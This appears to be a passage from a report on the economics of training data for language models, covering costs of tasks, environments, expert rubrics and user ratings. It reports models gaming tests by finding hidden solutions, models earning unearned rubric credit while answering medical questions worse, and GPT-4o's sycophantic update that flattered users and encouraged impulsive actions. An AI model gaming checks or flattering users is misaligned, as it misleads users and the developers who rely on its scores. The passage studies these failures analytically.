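| One task with its automatic check or rubric | Mostly $200 to $2,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex programming task | $20,000, but rare | A vendor's founder and others interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |

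Two founders also said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as sharing the work with other developers. Environments are another fixed cost. A $20,000 website that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task, while a $300,000 product used for 300 tasks adds $1,000. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars. Most of this money pays for software development rather than professional judgement.

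A rubric for difficult professional work can cost far more than $500. *ProfBench* (2025) reports that its contributors, who had doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience, spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. They wrote the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then graded models' answers, and reviewers could send the work back several times. At $150 an hour plus overhead, the contributor's time alone would cost $2,250 to $4,500 per task.

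Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for tasks. The company considers about $500 per task a sensible minimum and expects this to rise to a few thousand dollars within a year. Barber and Denain cite its estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing. By that estimate, raising the price of a task from $500 to $1,000 adds only 17% to the combined cost of the task and computing, so the higher price is worthwhile if the better task makes training at least 17% more useful.

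Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. Its estimate also values computing at the price xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. A developer's own computing may cost less, which would weaken the case for expensive tasks. The general point is still sound, because a faulty $200 task can waste computing worth many times its price.

### Outgrown tasks and faulty tests

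Tasks become less useful as models improve. Developers want a model to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, according to people interviewed by Barber and Denain, and may drop the task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. If a $1,000 task is useful for four models, it costs $250 per model. If the next model passes it 80% of the time, the developer has to buy a replacement, perhaps from a more senior expert. Rubrics written for current models' mistakes can also become less useful as models improve.

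Faulty tests are harder to notice than easy ones. A test that is too strict rejects correct programs that solve the problem in an unexpected way, and a lax one accepts wrong programs. If only 50 of a model's 1,000 programs are correct, and the test accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, about 48 wrong programs pass too, so nearly half of the rewarded programs are wrong.

Models also find ways around tests that work as intended. A programming task usually starts from an old version of a project, and a model may find the solution in later versions that the developer forgot to hide. Barber and Denain report that their interviewees considered resistance to such cheating the most important mark of quality. One founder said that making a check secure takes many rounds of revision. A lab researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

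Even a sound test covers only part of what an expert would notice. Two programs can pass the same test even though one is much easier to maintain. A model developer that wants the better design still needs a programmer's judgement, in a comparison or a rubric.

### Models that satisfy the rubric without answering well

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, using an AI rater, and had three stronger language models recheck the rater's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, the trained model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. Early in medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

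Many of the errors were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger rater than GPT-4o-mini, the share of rejected credit stayed at 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, without an upward trend. GPT-4o-mini's errors also cast some doubt on the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which relied on that model for both training and testing.

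A stronger rater doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the stronger rater, AI judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this failure to the weighted sum. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on detailed HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, about whether the answer made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care.

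Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missed emergency with a dozen easy pieces of advice. To prevent this, the study groups related criteria and gives credit only when the answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, the dangerous answer would get no credit for the formula if the formula, the safe dose and the explanation were in one group. The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the physician criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the score on the detailed criteria to 35.0.

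Regrouping takes no expert time, because a language model does it once before training. But the score after regrouping, 36.8, is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The size of the loss is uncertain because a language model also did the scoring. The problem also doesn't affect every subject equally. In creative and other writing, AI judges given no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. For medicine, the sensible precaution is to pay physicians for a second set of criteria and keep it out of training. Without that second set, the developer would have seen only the rise from 26.6 to 32.1.

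### Feedback from ordinary users

Users provide the cheapest judgements. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask the chatbot to regenerate an answer, or choose between two answers side by side. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a hundred rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive 5 million judgements a week. Getting that many from paid raters at $1.50 each would cost $7.5 million.

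User feedback also concerns real questions and the current model's answers, so it stays up to date without weekly contracts. Side-by-side choices are ordinary comparisons. Regenerated answers are harder to interpret, because a user who asks for another poem, for example, may have disliked the first or just wanted a second.

The main statistical problem with user feedback is that people choose whether to respond. The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 users for each of two answers. For both answers, 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Among satisfied users, 1% click thumbs-up on the plain answer and 5% on the flattering one.

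| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 900 | 800 |
| Thumbs-up | 9 | 40 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 20 |
| Positive share of ratings | 47% | 67% |

A flattering answer can get better ratings than a plain one that more users like, because only some users leave ratings. Collecting ratings from a million more users in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain. Asking a random sample of users to rate answers would reduce this selection bias, though some could still ignore the request. It wouldn't help with questions that users can't judge, such as whether a drug combination is safe.

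Pleasing users can also be the wrong goal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

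In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem, so its account doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible. It didn't report who had rated answers or how they differed from other users, so the effect of selection bias is unknown. But it did acknowledge that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

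Users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive user results. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. Developers who train on free user ratings therefore still need to pay people to check what the model learns from them.

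### Whether developers need less expert work

Rubrics reduce the expert cost of each graded answer, but their effect on the total cost depends on how long a rubric takes to write. The table shows the cost of 100,000 specialist comparisons and of 2,000 rubric tasks, at $150 an hour plus overhead. The shorter writing time is the earlier estimate for PRBench, and the longer one is the middle of the range for ProfBench.

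| What the developer buys | Time per item | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 comparisons | 15 minutes | 25,000 | $5.6 million |
| 2,000 rubric tasks | 4.5 hours | 9,000 | $2.0 million |
| 2,000 rubric tasks | 15 hours | 30,000 | $6.8 million |

The choice of 2,000 tasks is arbitrary, and a developer that covers many specialties and jurisdictions may need far more. It would also have to pay for reviews, replacements and a separate test set.

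Expert work shrinks most when one rubric fits a whole type of task. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard describe training a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their verdicts, and the team turns the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. If the experts spent ten minutes on each rewrite, their work would cost about $3,750. If the rubric were then used to grade eight rewrites of each of the 79,000 training questions, the expert cost would be about 0.6 cents per graded rewrite.

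The rubric and an automatic measure of search quality together improved search results by up to 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. This is promising, but the experts' own contribution to the gain is unclear, and the team used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones. In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues found that using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked worse than using a separate rubric for each, because the generic criteria missed what each question required. A hospital chatbot would therefore probably need many rubrics, while Vanguard's search tool needed one.

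Developers seem to be moving their spending rather than cutting it. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They also note that vendors that used to sell mainly human labels, including Mercor and Surge AI, now sell environments too. Some of that money goes to programmers who copy websites, but developers still need people who know the profession to write the tasks. A doctor who used to spend ten hours a week comparing 40 pairs of answers may now spend those hours on a single task, and developers will want doctors who can write tasks that the next model fails.
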